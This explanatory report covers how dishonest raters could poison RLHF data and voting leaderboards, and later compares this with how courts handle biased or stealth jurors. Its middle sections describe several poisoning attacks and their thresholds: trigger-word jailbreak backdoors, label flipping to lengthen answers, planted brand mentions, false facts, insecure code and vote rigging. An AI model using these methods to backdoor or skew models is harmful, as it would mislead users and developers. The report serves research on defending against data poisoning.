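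In another version, the crosswise model, careless answers can make it look as if some raters tamper when none do. Each rater considers two statements, one about tampering and one that is true of a known share of people, such as "My mother was born in January, February or March", which is true of about 25%. The rater reports only whether the answers to the two are the same or different. If nobody tampers, 75% should report "same", because they would answer "no" to both. Suppose that a tenth of the raters ignore the instructions and click randomly. Only half of them choose "same", which lowers the total to 72.5%, and the formula would then estimate that 5% of raters tamper. *Nothing but the truth?* warns that this inflation matters most when the true rate is zero or very low, as it may be for tampering. Raters who do tamper might also spoil the survey on purpose.

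Even an accurate count of the raters who have ever tampered wouldn't show how often they do it. Sehgal's team also matched the donated chat histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users to 712,930 submissions they had made on Prolific. Of these users, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but they had used it for only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the users accounted for 64% of those. Tampering may be more or less concentrated than this. The contractor who spoke to Cox tampered only "sometimes", and a developer would need to know what share of comparisons that covers.

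## How much damage can a few dishonest raters do?

The damage depends more on how many false ratings are about the same subject, and whether they push in the same direction, than on the share of all ratings that are false. This follows from simple arithmetic, and most of the experiments are consistent with it.

### Scattered and concentrated votes

Suppose 80% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B, and 10% of the labels then flip at random. A keeps nine tenths of its 80% and gains a tenth of B's 20%, so its share becomes 72% + 2%, or 74%. In general, if honest raters choose A with probability p and a fraction f of labels flips,

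A's new share = 0.5 + (p − 0.5) × (1 − 2f)

Random flips pull the share towards one half, but they can't reverse the order unless more than half of the labels flip. They do shrink the reward gap, which in the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 1.39 to 1.05, a loss of about a quarter.

If ten raters in a hundred were saboteurs who always chose B, A's share would fall to 72%, and A would still win comfortably. Ten careless raters who clicked at random would do less harm, leaving A's share at 77%.

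Tamperers can reverse the majority preference more easily when the subject is narrow and honest raters are closely divided. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, 1,000 might concern herbal medicine, with honest raters preferring the sceptical answer to the enthusiastic one by 60 to 40. If tamperers supply a share t of those 1,000 labels and always choose the enthusiastic answer, the sceptical answer's share is 0.6 × (1 − t), which drops below one half once t exceeds one sixth. So 167 false labels, less than 0.2% of the whole dataset, reverse the majority. The tamperers would need 376 labels if honest raters were split 80 to 20, but only 20 if the split were 51 to 49.

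The tamperers must also be assigned those comparisons. If 1,000 raters each receive 100 comparisons at random, each sees about one on herbal medicine, so supplying 167 false labels takes about 167 dishonest raters. If the developer instead sends all the herbal medicine comparisons to ten specialists, each judges about 100 of them, and two dishonest specialists are enough.

This calculation treats each subject as a separate election, but a reward model generalises from one subject to another. A reversed majority on one subject might therefore have little effect on the finished model, or it might change answers on subjects the tamperers never touched. Researchers have tested this by falsifying data and training models on it.

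### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr tested the backdoor that Casper and colleagues had warned about. They imagined a rater who writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to each, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. They simulated this rater by altering a dataset Anthropic had published, which contained about 42,500 human judgments of which answer was less harmful. They then trained versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

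The reward model was easy to corrupt. When trained on honest data, the smaller version scored the safer answer higher in about 73% of test pairs, with or without the secret word. False labels on 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, cut this to 42.5% when the word was present, so the model favoured the harmful answer more often than not. Without the word, its accuracy stayed at about 74%, so a developer testing it on ordinary requests would not have noticed the problem.

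The finished language model was much harder to corrupt. The secret word reliably produced harmful answers only when about 5% of the data was false, ten times the share that had damaged the reward model. A share of 3% was enough if all the false labels concerned murder, but the effect then mostly stayed within that topic. A 3% share was also enough if the last stage of training went through the data twice, though the backdoor was weaker than at 5%.

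One reason for the difference is that a rater can't choose what the language model writes in the last stage of training, so the model has to produce a harmful answer by itself before the corrupted reward model can reinforce it. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates false labels because it already has to tolerate so much disagreement among honest raters. They thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker, even though their set-up made the attack easier. Nobody checked the labels, and the last stage of training reused the attacker's own prompts.

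Most raters cannot add secret words, because they judge prompts that somebody else wrote. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who can change only the labels. They designed their attack, RankPoison, to make a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model give longer answers, which cost more when companies charge by length. They flipped 5% of the labels in a public dataset of safety comparisons. The resulting model gave a longer answer than the honestly trained one to 73% of test prompts, and the average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens (short pieces of text).

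Which labels they flipped made a large difference. When they flipped the same number at random from pairs in which the longer answer had lost, the model gave longer answers to only 57% of prompts. The random flips also did more damage to safety, raising the share of harmful answers from 7.4% with honest data to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% under RankPoison. The reward model's accuracy in recognising the safer answer fell only from 69.9% to 69.0% under RankPoison. However, RankPoison assumes an attacker who can examine the entire dataset before deciding which labels to falsify, and a rater normally sees only their own assignments.

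In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) imagined a still more powerful attacker, who writes the answers as well as the labels and adds the resulting comparisons to a dataset that other people will use. The attacker's aim was to make FLAN-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. The false comparisons amounted to 1% of one dataset and just under 5% of another.

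The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 attempts. An attempt counted as a success if the wanted mentions kept increasing and appeared in at least 10% of answers after three rounds of training. In ten of the twelve attempts to produce favourable mentions, the model included the name in at least 95% of its answers, often when it was irrelevant to the question. Mentions this frequent make poor sabotage, because anybody who tried the model would notice them. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they appeared in at most 3% of answers.

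The planted answers had also served as examples in an earlier stage of training, so the language model had learned to imitate them before the reward model scored anything. When the researchers used an honest reward model to choose among the corrupted model's answers, it seldom picked one with the planted name unless most of the candidates contained it. An ordinary rater who only clicks on A or B has no similar way to supply text for the model to imitate.

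### The smallest number of flips

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) derives upper and lower limits on the smallest number of labels an attacker with full knowledge would have to flip to get a given result. Its reward model describes each answer with a list of numbers and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. If a dataset has far more comparisons than there are numbers in the list, many different sets of flipped labels lead to the same weights, and the attacker could look for the smallest set.

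In practice, the method reduced the number of false labels only modestly. It started from the RankPoison attack, with 5% of labels flipped, and was meant to produce the same effect with fewer flips. It needed 8% to 13% fewer on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, and 20% to 30% fewer on one of about 161,000. At best, the share of false labels fell from 5% to about 3.5%. The attack also lost some of its force on the larger dataset. For one model, the increase in answer length dropped from 55% to 27%. On a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, the method didn't reduce the number of flips, because the dataset was too small for the number of features in the models.

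The theory assumes an attacker who knows every honest label and how the reward model represents each answer, which a contractor is unlikely to know. The lower limit is more useful to a developer, because it indicates how far a given number of untrusted labels could move the reward model under those assumptions. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites a more reassuring analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that an attacker who adds false comparisons to a fixed dataset may need many of them to distort the training.

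### One user's clicks

An ordinary user knows nothing about the dataset but, unlike many contractors, can write their own prompts. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated a single user who gets a chatbot to state a falsehood some of the time and clicks thumbs-up when it does. One falsehood was that an animal called a "wag" lives in the African jungle. They mixed 200 such ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on all 2,000.

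Before the training, the model chose the false statement about wags in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the kind of prompt the user had written. For false financial news, such as a sudden fall in share prices, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

Adding honest ratings diluted the effect surprisingly little. With 100 false ratings on financial news and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false option 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of false ratings matters more than their share, because the false ratings all push towards the same statement, while ordinary ratings on other subjects neither support nor oppose it. The herbal medicine example works the same way, because none of the other 99,000 comparisons concern herbal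 medicine.

The multiple-choice results probably exaggerate the danger, because people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between the truth and one particular falsehood. When the researchers asked what a wag was without offering choices, the model reverted to what it had learned earlier, even after training on 5,000 ratings, 2,000 of them false. In a preliminary test with 5,000 false ratings out of 10,000, 16% of answers to open questions contained false statements.

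The results for insecure code were different. After 200 false ratings in favour of code that skips a security check, 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended programming tasks had the flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new "fact".

The training method also mattered. The main experiments used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons between pairs of answers, the reported figures for the imaginary animals were only 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable, but 11% is far below the 65% in the main experiments.

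### How many false labels halve the signal?

These attackers all wanted something specific. A saboteur who just wants a worse model might give wrong ratings on every subject, and so might a large number of careless people. In the study of secretly swapped choices, Wu also tested this by randomly flipping between 10% and 50% of the labels in 160,800 of Anthropic's comparisons. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on the data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

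The main measure was the margin, the average difference in score between the answer people had preferred and the one they had rejected. False labels on 16.3% of the data halved the margin for the smaller model, and 32.6% did so for the larger one. The vote-counting formula gives a similar result. For a pair on which honest raters split 80 to 20, randomly flipping 22% of the labels halves the reward gap.

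A standard accuracy test would have missed much of the damage. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, however narrowly. With 10% of labels flipped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but the reward model disagreed with one trained on honest labels on 11% of the pairs. Many of these changes cancelled out because some pairs went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

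The effect again depended on which pairs were mislabeled. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners left most of the signal in place, while flipping them on the 30% that were the closest calls almost destroyed it. This is a concern with honest raters as well as dishonest ones, because a tired or undecided person is most likely to give an unreliable answer on a close call.

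Wu then used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half the labels had been flipped, the choice was no better than a random pick. The reward model's scores for its chosen answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the selection was working.

Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of ratings. Correcting it changed which answer counted as the better one in nearly half of the examples, yet people discovered it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release. No plausible group of saboteurs could falsify half of a large dataset, but if errors on that scale went unnoticed for months, a few hundred false labels could easily escape attention.

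### Votes on public rankings

Dishonest raters can distort a ranking of chatbots more easily than they can change the chatbots themselves. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula. Even if no model is trained on the votes, developers use the ranking to judge and advertise their products, so a false ranking could influence which models they build next.

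*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used a simulated copy of the site to estimate how many dishonest votes an attacker would need. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Because the site picks models at random, the attacker has to wait for the right one, and the simulated attacker needed about 45,000 conversations in the first case and 206,000 in the second.

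The study also tested whether hiding the models' names protects the vote. Simple software could often tell from an answer's wording, with more than 95% accuracy, whether it came from a particular model.

These figures assume a site without protection against automated voting. Chatbot Arena already had some, and its developers worked with the researchers to add more, including a login. They said at the time that they knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

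An attacker can change the favoured model's position by voting in contests between other models, because all the scores are linked. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with about 1.7 million past votes. Twenty thousand dishonest votes lifted a model by about ten places on average if the attacker voted dishonestly in every contest, but by only about four if the attacker did so only in contests involving that model. The paper reports that a few hundred votes could be enough for a smaller rise. An earlier paper, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), found in a simulation that making 10% of the votes dishonest moved each of three models by more than four places.

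A ranking can be this fragile even without an attacker. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found, in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes, or three in every 100,000, changed the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena. They could identify those votes only in hindsight, with the complete data, so a real attacker would need more votes. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert raters and carefully written questions, were noticeably more robust.

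The leading models' scores are so close that a tiny change in two of them can change which model ranks first. The same tiny change in a reward model would make almost no difference to the answers people receive.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Published figures for how much of the data must be tampered with range from 0.003% to almost a third, mainly because they refer to different kinds of damage. A few votes can swap two nearly equal entries in a ranking. False labels on 0.5% of the data can teach a reward model to respond to a secret word, and about 5% can carry that response into the finished model. Halving what a reward model has learned takes tampering with between a sixth and a third of the data. The 0.5% figure is therefore not the amount of tampering that ruins a chatbot.

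The attackers also had different powers. Baumgärtner's team let its attacker write the answers, while Rando and Tramèr's attacker and Hillel's user wrote the prompts. Only the attackers in Wang's, Kusaka's and Wu's experiments couldn't change the prompts or answers, which is also true of raters in most paid comparison work. But Wang's and Kusaka's attackers could study the whole dataset. None of these experiments tested the most ordinary case, in which a rater sees a few hundred assigned pairs and falsifies some of the ratings with a particular aim.

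Findings appear to conflict on whether the share or the number of false labels matters more. Rando and Tramèr found that training twice on data with 3% false labels had less effect than training once with 5%, and inferred that the share mattered more. Hillel and colleagues concluded that the number mattered more. But Rando and Tramèr repeated the same examples, including the honest ones, while Hillel's team added honest ratings on unrelated subjects. Both results make sense if what matters is the share of false labels among those that bear on the same behaviour, so that adding honest ratings about cooking, for example, wouldn't reduce the effect of false ones about medicine.

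There is little evidence on how model size affects the damage. Rando and Tramèr found no clear difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Wu's larger reward model withstood about twice as many false labels as the smaller one, but the two also had different designs, so size may not be the reason. The language models in these experiments are small and old by the standards of 2026, and nobody has published a similar test on a leading company's current model.

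Finally, the dishonest raters were all simulated. A program that flips labels doesn't get tired, misread answers or have second thoughts, whereas human saboteurs would make mistakes, some of which would help the model. Developers also review their data and discard some of it, a step most of these experiments left out. For both reasons, the experiments probably overstate what the same number of human saboteurs could do.

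None of these figures apply to training in which a program checks the answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that such training uses no outside preferences that a rater could falsify.

### One saboteur among thousands

The contractor told Cox that their false ratings probably made little difference, and for scattered sabotage the evidence supports this. Suppose the contractor was one of 500 equally busy raters and falsified a fifth of their comparisons. The false labels would be 0.04% of the total. That is less than a tenth of the smallest share that Rando and Tramèr found to corrupt a reward model, in an attack that used a secret word. One rater in 1,000 who always chose the worse answer would lower an 80% majority for the better answer only to 79.9%.

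More saboteurs might not do much more damage if they acted separately. If 3% of raters tampered for their own reasons, some of their votes would cancel out. For example, one might mark down answers that favour a political party while another marked down answers that criticise it. If the same people agreed on a secret word and could write their own prompts, they would supply several times as many false labels as it took to corrupt Rando and Tramèr's reward model. They might also affect the finished model on a single topic. It would be hard to get dozens of contractors to cooperate secretly, though an outside party willing to pay them might manage it.

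A lone saboteur has much more influence in a small project. Rando and Tramèr doubted that an attacker could supply 5% of a dataset, but in a team of 20 equally productive doctors, each doctor supplies 5%. The work that companies now give to specialists is often like this, on narrow subjects where few other people's ratings affect the same answers. A doctor who wanted the model to recommend one of two treatments that the profession already disagrees about would need to outvote only a few colleagues.

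A user can also submit more than one rating, and Hillel's results suggest that a few hundred on the same subject could matter. Whether they would matter in a commercial chatbot depends on whether the company trains on user ratings and how many it accepts from one account. If it accepted at most ten ratings per account on any one subject, 200 false ratings would require 20 accounts.

None of these experiments tested false grading criteria, so their percentages may greatly understate what one dishonest specialist could do by writing them.

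## How do courts deal with jurors who are not impartial?

A doctor in a team of 20 supplies 5% of the ratings, but a single juror can prevent a verdict. American criminal juries usually have twelve members, who must all agree to convict or acquit. If one refuses, the judge may have to declare a mistrial, and the prosecutor then decides whether to retry the case. Courts therefore try hard to keep dishonest people off juries, but they must also avoid removing people who honestly doubt the evidence, which has proved harder.

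### Choosing the twelve

A court summons a pool of citizens, largely at random, and the judge or the lawyers question them in a procedure called voir dire. The judge often asks the whole group general questions, such as whether anyone has heard about the case. A judge worried about publicity can instead question people one at a time, away from the others, but this takes longer (Locatelli, 2011, *Personal Beliefs and Public Print*).

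Lawyers can ask the judge to remove any potential juror who can't be impartial, such as the defendant's cousin or a person who admits they have already decided the case. They can make any number of these challenges for cause, but the judge removes the person only if he or she accepts the reason. Each side also has a fixed number of peremptory challenges, which let it remove a person without giving a reason. In most federal felony trials the defence has ten and the prosecution six. A lawyer can use them against someone who gives all the right answers but still seems hostile.

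A lawyer can also use peremptory challenges to act on a prejudice. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), a prosecutor had removed all four black people from the jury pool, and an all-white jury had convicted a black man of burglary. The Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not remove jurors because of their race. If the defence can point to signs of discrimination, the prosecutor must give a reason unrelated to race, and the judge decides whether that reason is genuine. Later decisions applied the rule to defence lawyers and to challenges based on sex.

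Under *Batson*, a lawyer's reason for striking a juror can be weak as long as it is honest. The trial judge got this wrong in the case that led to *United States v. Thomas* (1997), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Prosecutors in a drug trial wanted to strike the last black person in the pool, saying he had not made eye contact with them. The judge believed them but kept the man because he thought the reason was too weak. The man became Juror No. 5, and the other jurors were soon complaining about him.

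Lawyers are not very good at guessing which jurors are against them. Zeisel and Diamond (1978), in *The Effect of Peremptory Challenges on Jury and Verdict*, studied twelve criminal trials in a federal court in Chicago. They asked people whom the lawyers had removed by peremptory challenge to stay, watch the trial and vote. They combined these votes with those of the real jurors to estimate how the jury would have voted without the challenges. They then scored the lawyers from −100, for always removing the wrong people, to +100, for always removing the right ones. Defence lawyers averaged about 17 and prosecutors about zero, with large differences between individuals.

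Zeisel and Diamond thought the challenges might have changed the verdict in three of the twelve trials. That is a lot for such an inaccurate method, but twelve trials is a small sample, and the people who were struck knew their votes could not send anyone to prison.

England relies much less on selection. Parliament abolished the defence's peremptory challenges in 1988, and prosecutors keep only a rarely used power to ask a juror to "stand by". Lawyers can still challenge jurors for cause, but they normally can't question them to find one. If a jury has deliberated for over two hours without agreeing, the judge can accept a verdict supported by ten of the twelve. A single juror then can't block the verdict, whether they are corrupt or have honest doubts.

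### Jurors who already have an opinion

A juror may know about a case before the trial. The leading decision on this problem concerns Leslie Irvin, whom police in Indiana arrested in 1955 over six murders. Newspapers that reached about 95% of homes in the county reported that he had confessed and described his earlier convictions. The court called 430 people and excused 268 because they had fixed opinions about his guilt. Of the twelve who served, eight said they thought he was guilty but promised to be impartial. The jury sentenced him to death.

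The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961). It held that a juror may already have heard of the case if he can "lay aside his impression or opinion" and decide on the evidence. In a time of mass media, a stricter rule would exclude almost everyone who was well qualified. The justices accepted that Irvin's jurors had sincerely promised to do this, but gave the promises little weight because so many of the jurors had admitted to prejudice. One had said, "You can't forget what you hear and see." The justices also suspected that having to answer in front of other people had encouraged the jurors to say they could be fair.

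The same test produced the opposite result in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Skilling v. United States* (2010). Jeffrey Skilling had run Enron, a Houston energy company whose collapse hurt thousands of people in the city. Before his trial, the judge sent 400 possible jurors 77 written questions, most of them drafted by Skilling's lawyers. The questions covered where people got their news, what they thought had caused the collapse, and whether they knew anyone it had affected. The two sides agreed to exclude everyone who said an existing opinion would stop them from being impartial. The judge then questioned the rest individually, let the lawyers ask more questions, and approved 38 people. The lawyers could strike some of these before the court seated the final jury.

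Skilling complained that the questioning in court had taken only five hours and that the judge had believed any prospective juror who claimed to be fair. Three justices agreed that the questioning was inadequate. The majority thought it was enough, because Houston was a large city, more than four years had passed since Enron's collapse, and nobody had broadcast a confession. It also noted that the jury had acquitted Skilling on nine of 28 charges. The U.S. Supreme Court had already held, in *Murphy v. Florida* (1975), that reading about a crime or a defendant's record does not in itself make a juror unfit.

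### Can people set an opinion aside?

Most psychologists who have tested this are more pessimistic than the courts. *The Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Juror Verdicts* (Steblay and colleagues, 1999) combined 44 tests with 5,755 participants. People who had seen negative publicity about a defendant were more likely to choose a guilty verdict, with an average correlation of 0.16. If the two groups were the same size and half of all participants voted guilty, that would mean guilty votes from about 58% of those who had seen the publicity and 42% of the others. A later meta-analysis of 98 results, *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, found that favourable publicity also had an effect, making people less likely to think the defendant guilty. The size of the effect varied with the crime, the delay before the verdict, and whether the researchers measured the opinions of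 individuals or of whole juries.

Judges have often dismissed this research because participants typically read a short summary of an invented case. In *Are Lab Studies on PTP Generalizable?*, Daftary-Kapur and Penrod (2014) tried to answer that objection by following a real trial, over the fatal police shooting of Sean Bell in New York. Over ten weeks, 115 New Yorkers and 156 people in Boston received the testimony online in six instalments, roughly as the trial went on. The New Yorkers had been reading about the case for 14 months. Few of the Bostonians had heard of it, so the researchers gave them five or ten newspaper articles that favoured one side.

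In Boston, 62.8% of volunteers who read articles favouring the prosecution found the officers guilty of at least one offence, compared with 40% of those who read articles favouring the defence. In New York the figures were 72.4% and 40.6%. The Boston result is better evidence that the coverage influenced verdicts, because the researchers there decided what people read. New Yorkers who already distrusted the police may have paid more attention to news critical of them. The volunteers' verdicts also can't be compared with a real jury's, because the officers chose to be tried by a judge, who acquitted them.

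Bruschke, a communication scholar, thinks the danger of pretrial publicity is greatly exaggerated. Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury’s Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity* describes his studies of real federal trials, in which conviction rates were the same for heavily publicised cases as for cases with no publicity. One study, which Locatelli also discusses, covered every federal trial for first-degree murder over two years. About 46% had received no coverage, and one was the subject of 141 articles. But publicity could have an effect that the studies miss if famous defendants have better lawyers, or if judges who expect trouble choose juries more carefully. The studies do suggest that real courts keep the effect fairly small, or that it was small to begin with.

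There is less support for relying on jurors' own claims that they can be impartial. Moran and Cutler (1991), in *The Prejudicial Impact of Pretrial Publicity*, surveyed people in areas where a case had been in the news. Those who knew more about the case were more inclined to think the defendant guilty, but they were just as likely to say they could be impartial. Kerr, Kramer and colleagues (1991), in *On the Effectiveness of Voir Dire in Criminal Cases with Prejudicial Pretrial Publicity*, compared such claims with verdicts in a mock trial. Among people who had seen prejudicial news, those who said they could be fair voted much like those who doubted it.

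*Pretrial Publicity’s Effects on Jurors’ and Judges’ Decisions* reaches a similar conclusion about judges, who often believe they can talk a juror out of a bias and are usually wrong. Temple Law's *Your Bias Is Rubbing Off on Me* (2019) reports that asking jurors whether they can put the news out of their minds has only a limited effect. Most of these jurors are honest, but they don't know how much the news has influenced them, so their promise to ignore it is weak evidence of what they will do.

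### Jurors who lie to be chosen

Someone with a hidden agenda knows they are biased and will answer questions as a fair-minded person would. Courts call such people stealth jurors. A stealth juror might want to free a friend, punish an industry or write a book about the trial.

Nobody knows how many stealth jurors there are, but jurors often leave things out when questioned. Seltzer, Venuti and Lopes (1991), in *Juror Honesty During the Voir Dire*, interviewed former jurors from criminal trials in Washington, D.C. They found a non-disclosure rate of about 25% for questions about whether jurors or their families had been victims of crime, and nearly 30% for questions about ties to law enforcement. Many of these people were probably embarrassed, had forgotten, or didn't think that a burglary years ago counted, so the figures can't be used to estimate how common stealth jurors are. They do show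 how easily one could go unnoticed.

Courts usually discover a stealth juror by luck. In 2011, a New York jury convicted four people in a large tax fraud case. One juror, Catherine Conrad, then wrote a letter to a prosecutor praising the government's work, and the defence began to look into her background. She had told the court that her education ended with a bachelor's degree, but she was a lawyer whose licence had been suspended. Without the letter, her answers might never have attracted attention. She later testified that she had lied to make herself more "marketable" as a juror. The judge granted three of the defendants a new trial, and the fourth won one on appeal.

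To get a new trial because a juror lied, a party normally has to show two things under *McDonough Power Equipment v. Greenwood* (1984). The juror must have answered an important question dishonestly, not just mistakenly, and a truthful answer would have provided grounds for a challenge for cause.

The best evidence that a juror lied may be inadmissible. In *Warger v. Shauers* (2014), a man who had lost a leg in a road accident sued the other driver and lost. A juror then reported that the forewoman had said during deliberations that her daughter had caused a fatal crash and that a lawsuit would have ruined her daughter's life. The man argued that the forewoman had lied when she said she could be impartial. The Supreme Court refused to consider the juror's report, because a federal rule excludes almost all evidence of what jurors say in deliberations when someone challenges a verdict.

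This secrecy does not protect a stealth juror from punishment. When the businessman Wilbur Foshay stood trial for fraud in Minneapolis, Genevieve Clark got onto the jury by hiding that she had once worked for his company. She was the only juror who voted to acquit. A judge convicted her of contempt of court, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Clark v. United States* (1933). Her crime was deceiving the court, since her vote alone would not have been a crime.

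### Jurors who refuse to apply the law

Other jurors have no connection to the case but reject the law itself or its use against a particular defendant. Lawyers call it nullification when a juror deliberately votes against the law and the evidence. In 1735, New York jurors acquitted the newspaper publisher John Peter Zenger of libel, and in the nineteenth century some juries refused to convict people under laws that required the return of escaped slaves. Many people now admire those verdicts. But in 1955 a Mississippi jury acquitted the men who murdered Emmett Till, a black fourteen-year-old, and the Second Circuit cites this as a shameful example of the same practice.

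Jurors can get away with nullification because English and American judges have not been able to punish them for their verdicts since a case in 1670, and because an acquittal is final. The Second Circuit nevertheless holds that jurors have the power to nullify but not the right, and that a judge who learns of nullification in time must try to prevent it. Judges have difficulty learning of it, as the judge in the *Thomas* trial found with Juror No. 5.

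Near the end of that trial, six jurors complained that Juror No. 5 was squeaking his shoe, rustling sweet wrappers and saying "yeah, yes" when defence lawyers spoke. The judge interviewed every juror in private and decided to keep him. After deliberations began, another juror wrote that the jury could not reach a verdict because of him. In a second round of interviews, some jurors said he had shouted, called the others racists and nearly hit someone, but one thought the others were picking on him.

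At least five jurors said that Juror No. 5 refused to convict, but they gave different reasons. One said it was because the defendants were his "people". Two thought he saw drug dealing as commonplace, and two others said he believed the defendants had needed the money. Yet four remembered him calling the evidence insufficient or unreliable. Juror No. 5 told the judge that he wanted "substantive evidence" and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge concluded that he would not convict whatever the evidence, and dismissed him. The remaining eleven convicted several defendants on the next working day.

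The Second Circuit threw out the convictions. It agreed that a judge may remove a juror who refuses to apply the law, but not if there is "any possibility" that the juror simply finds the evidence unconvincing. It took this rule from an earlier case in Washington, D.C. Since several jurors had heard Juror No. 5 criticise the evidence, the judge should have kept him.

The rule is this strict partly because jurors who want to convict may sincerely come to see a lone dissenter as lawless. If their suspicions were enough to remove a juror, a majority could get rid of anyone who held out against it, and the defendant would lose the protection of a unanimous verdict. The rule also protects the secrecy of deliberations. To find out whether a juror is defying the law or doubting the witnesses, a judge would have to question the juror's reasoning, and jurors who expected such questions might not speak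 freely. The court admitted that its rule would let some misconduct go unpunished, and called this the "lesser of two evils".

A judge can still remove a juror if the juror provides the proof. In a Florida case that the Second Circuit discusses, a juror wrote to the judge that her religious beliefs would not let her live with a guilty verdict for any of the defendants, because she was sure a cleverer person had led them into the crime. The judge had told the jury that entrapment was not an issue. He removed her, and an appeals court upheld the removal.

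A judge can also act on evidence from outside the jury room. In *United States v. Spruill* (2015), a defendant cited *Thomas* to object to the removal of an alleged holdout. The Second Circuit rejected the argument because the juror's bias came from an outside source and the judge had established it without asking about the deliberations.

These rules catch jurors who are open about what they are doing. A juror who plans to acquit regardless of the evidence, but talks only about unreliable witnesses, is almost impossible to remove. Much the same is true of a rater who can give a plausible reason for choosing the worse answer.

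### Excluding opponents of the death penalty

Removing people for their attitudes can also bias a jury, even when each removal is justified. In American trials where the death penalty is possible, the same jury usually decides guilt and then the sentence. Courts exclude people whose opposition to the death penalty would prevent or substantially impair their work on the sentence, a practice called death qualification. Opponents who say they can set their beliefs aside may still serve.

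An Arkansas judge removed eight people for this reason before the trial of Ardia McCree, who was accused of killing a shop owner. The jury convicted him but chose life imprisonment. McCree argued that the exclusions had made the jury more likely to convict him. Two lower federal courts agreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in 1986 in *Lockhart v. McCree*.

McCree had relied on 15 studies. The majority found that only six tried to measure how death qualification affects decisions about guilt, and that the Court had already rejected three of those in 1968 as too tentative. The other three used volunteers, who had taken no oath and were not deciding a real person's fate. The majority's most serious objection was that five of the six did not account for "nullifiers", people so opposed to the death penalty that they could not judge guilt fairly. Since everyone agreed that courts may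 exclude nullifiers, a study that includes them will exaggerate how much a proper exclusion changes the jury.

Cowan, Thompson and Ellsworth's *The Effects of Death Qualification on Jurors' Predisposition to Convict and on the Quality of Deliberation* (1984) did account for them. In the study, 288 adults in California watched a two-and-a-half-hour videotape of a murder trial. Before any discussion, 78% of those who could have served in a capital trial voted guilty, compared with 53% of those whom a court would have excluded for their views on the death penalty.

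Only 30 of the 288 belonged to the second group, so leaving them out raised the overall vote for guilt only from about 75% to 78%. The effect on juries could still be important, because one determined juror can prevent a verdict. In a later article, Thompson cites estimates that death qualification excludes between 11% and 17% of people who could serve in other trials. If courts drew juries of twelve at random, between 75% and 89% of juries would include at least one such person, whereas no jury does after death qualification.

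Death qualification also changes who serves. *Due Process vs. Crime Control* (Fitzgerald and Ellsworth, 1984) surveyed 811 people in California and found that it would exclude about a quarter of black respondents and about a sixth of white ones, and more women than men. People who reject the death penalty also tend to worry more about convicting the innocent, so screening jurors for their views on sentencing removes some of the people who would be most sceptical of the prosecution's evidence.

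Death-qualified juries exclude people whose opposition to the death penalty would impair their work as jurors. In *Lockhart v. McCree*, the U.S. Supreme Court's majority assumed for the sake of argument that such juries convict somewhat more often, but still found no violation of the Constitution. It reasoned that a jury is impartial if each member will apply the law conscientiously, that nobody is entitled to a particular balance of opinions, and that trying to balance jurors' predispositions would be unworkable. Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought that excluding these jurors disregarded the defendant's rights, and quoted a scholar's 1961 warning that it would remove those most likely to resolve doubts in the defendant's favour.

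Later research mostly supports Marshall on the facts. The Capital Jury Project interviewed people who had served on real capital juries. Its researchers concluded that the selection process produces juries that are more likely to convict and to impose a death sentence, and tend to overlook reasons for mercy, according to Capital Punishment in Context's *Death Qualification*. But interviews after a trial can't show how a different jury would have voted in the same case, so the experiments remain the better evidence on guilty verdicts.

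### Safeguards during the trial

Once selected, jurors swear to give a true verdict "according to the law and the evidence". The oath might make a conscientious juror more careful, but people who lied to get onto the jury have already shown they are willing to break a promise to the court.

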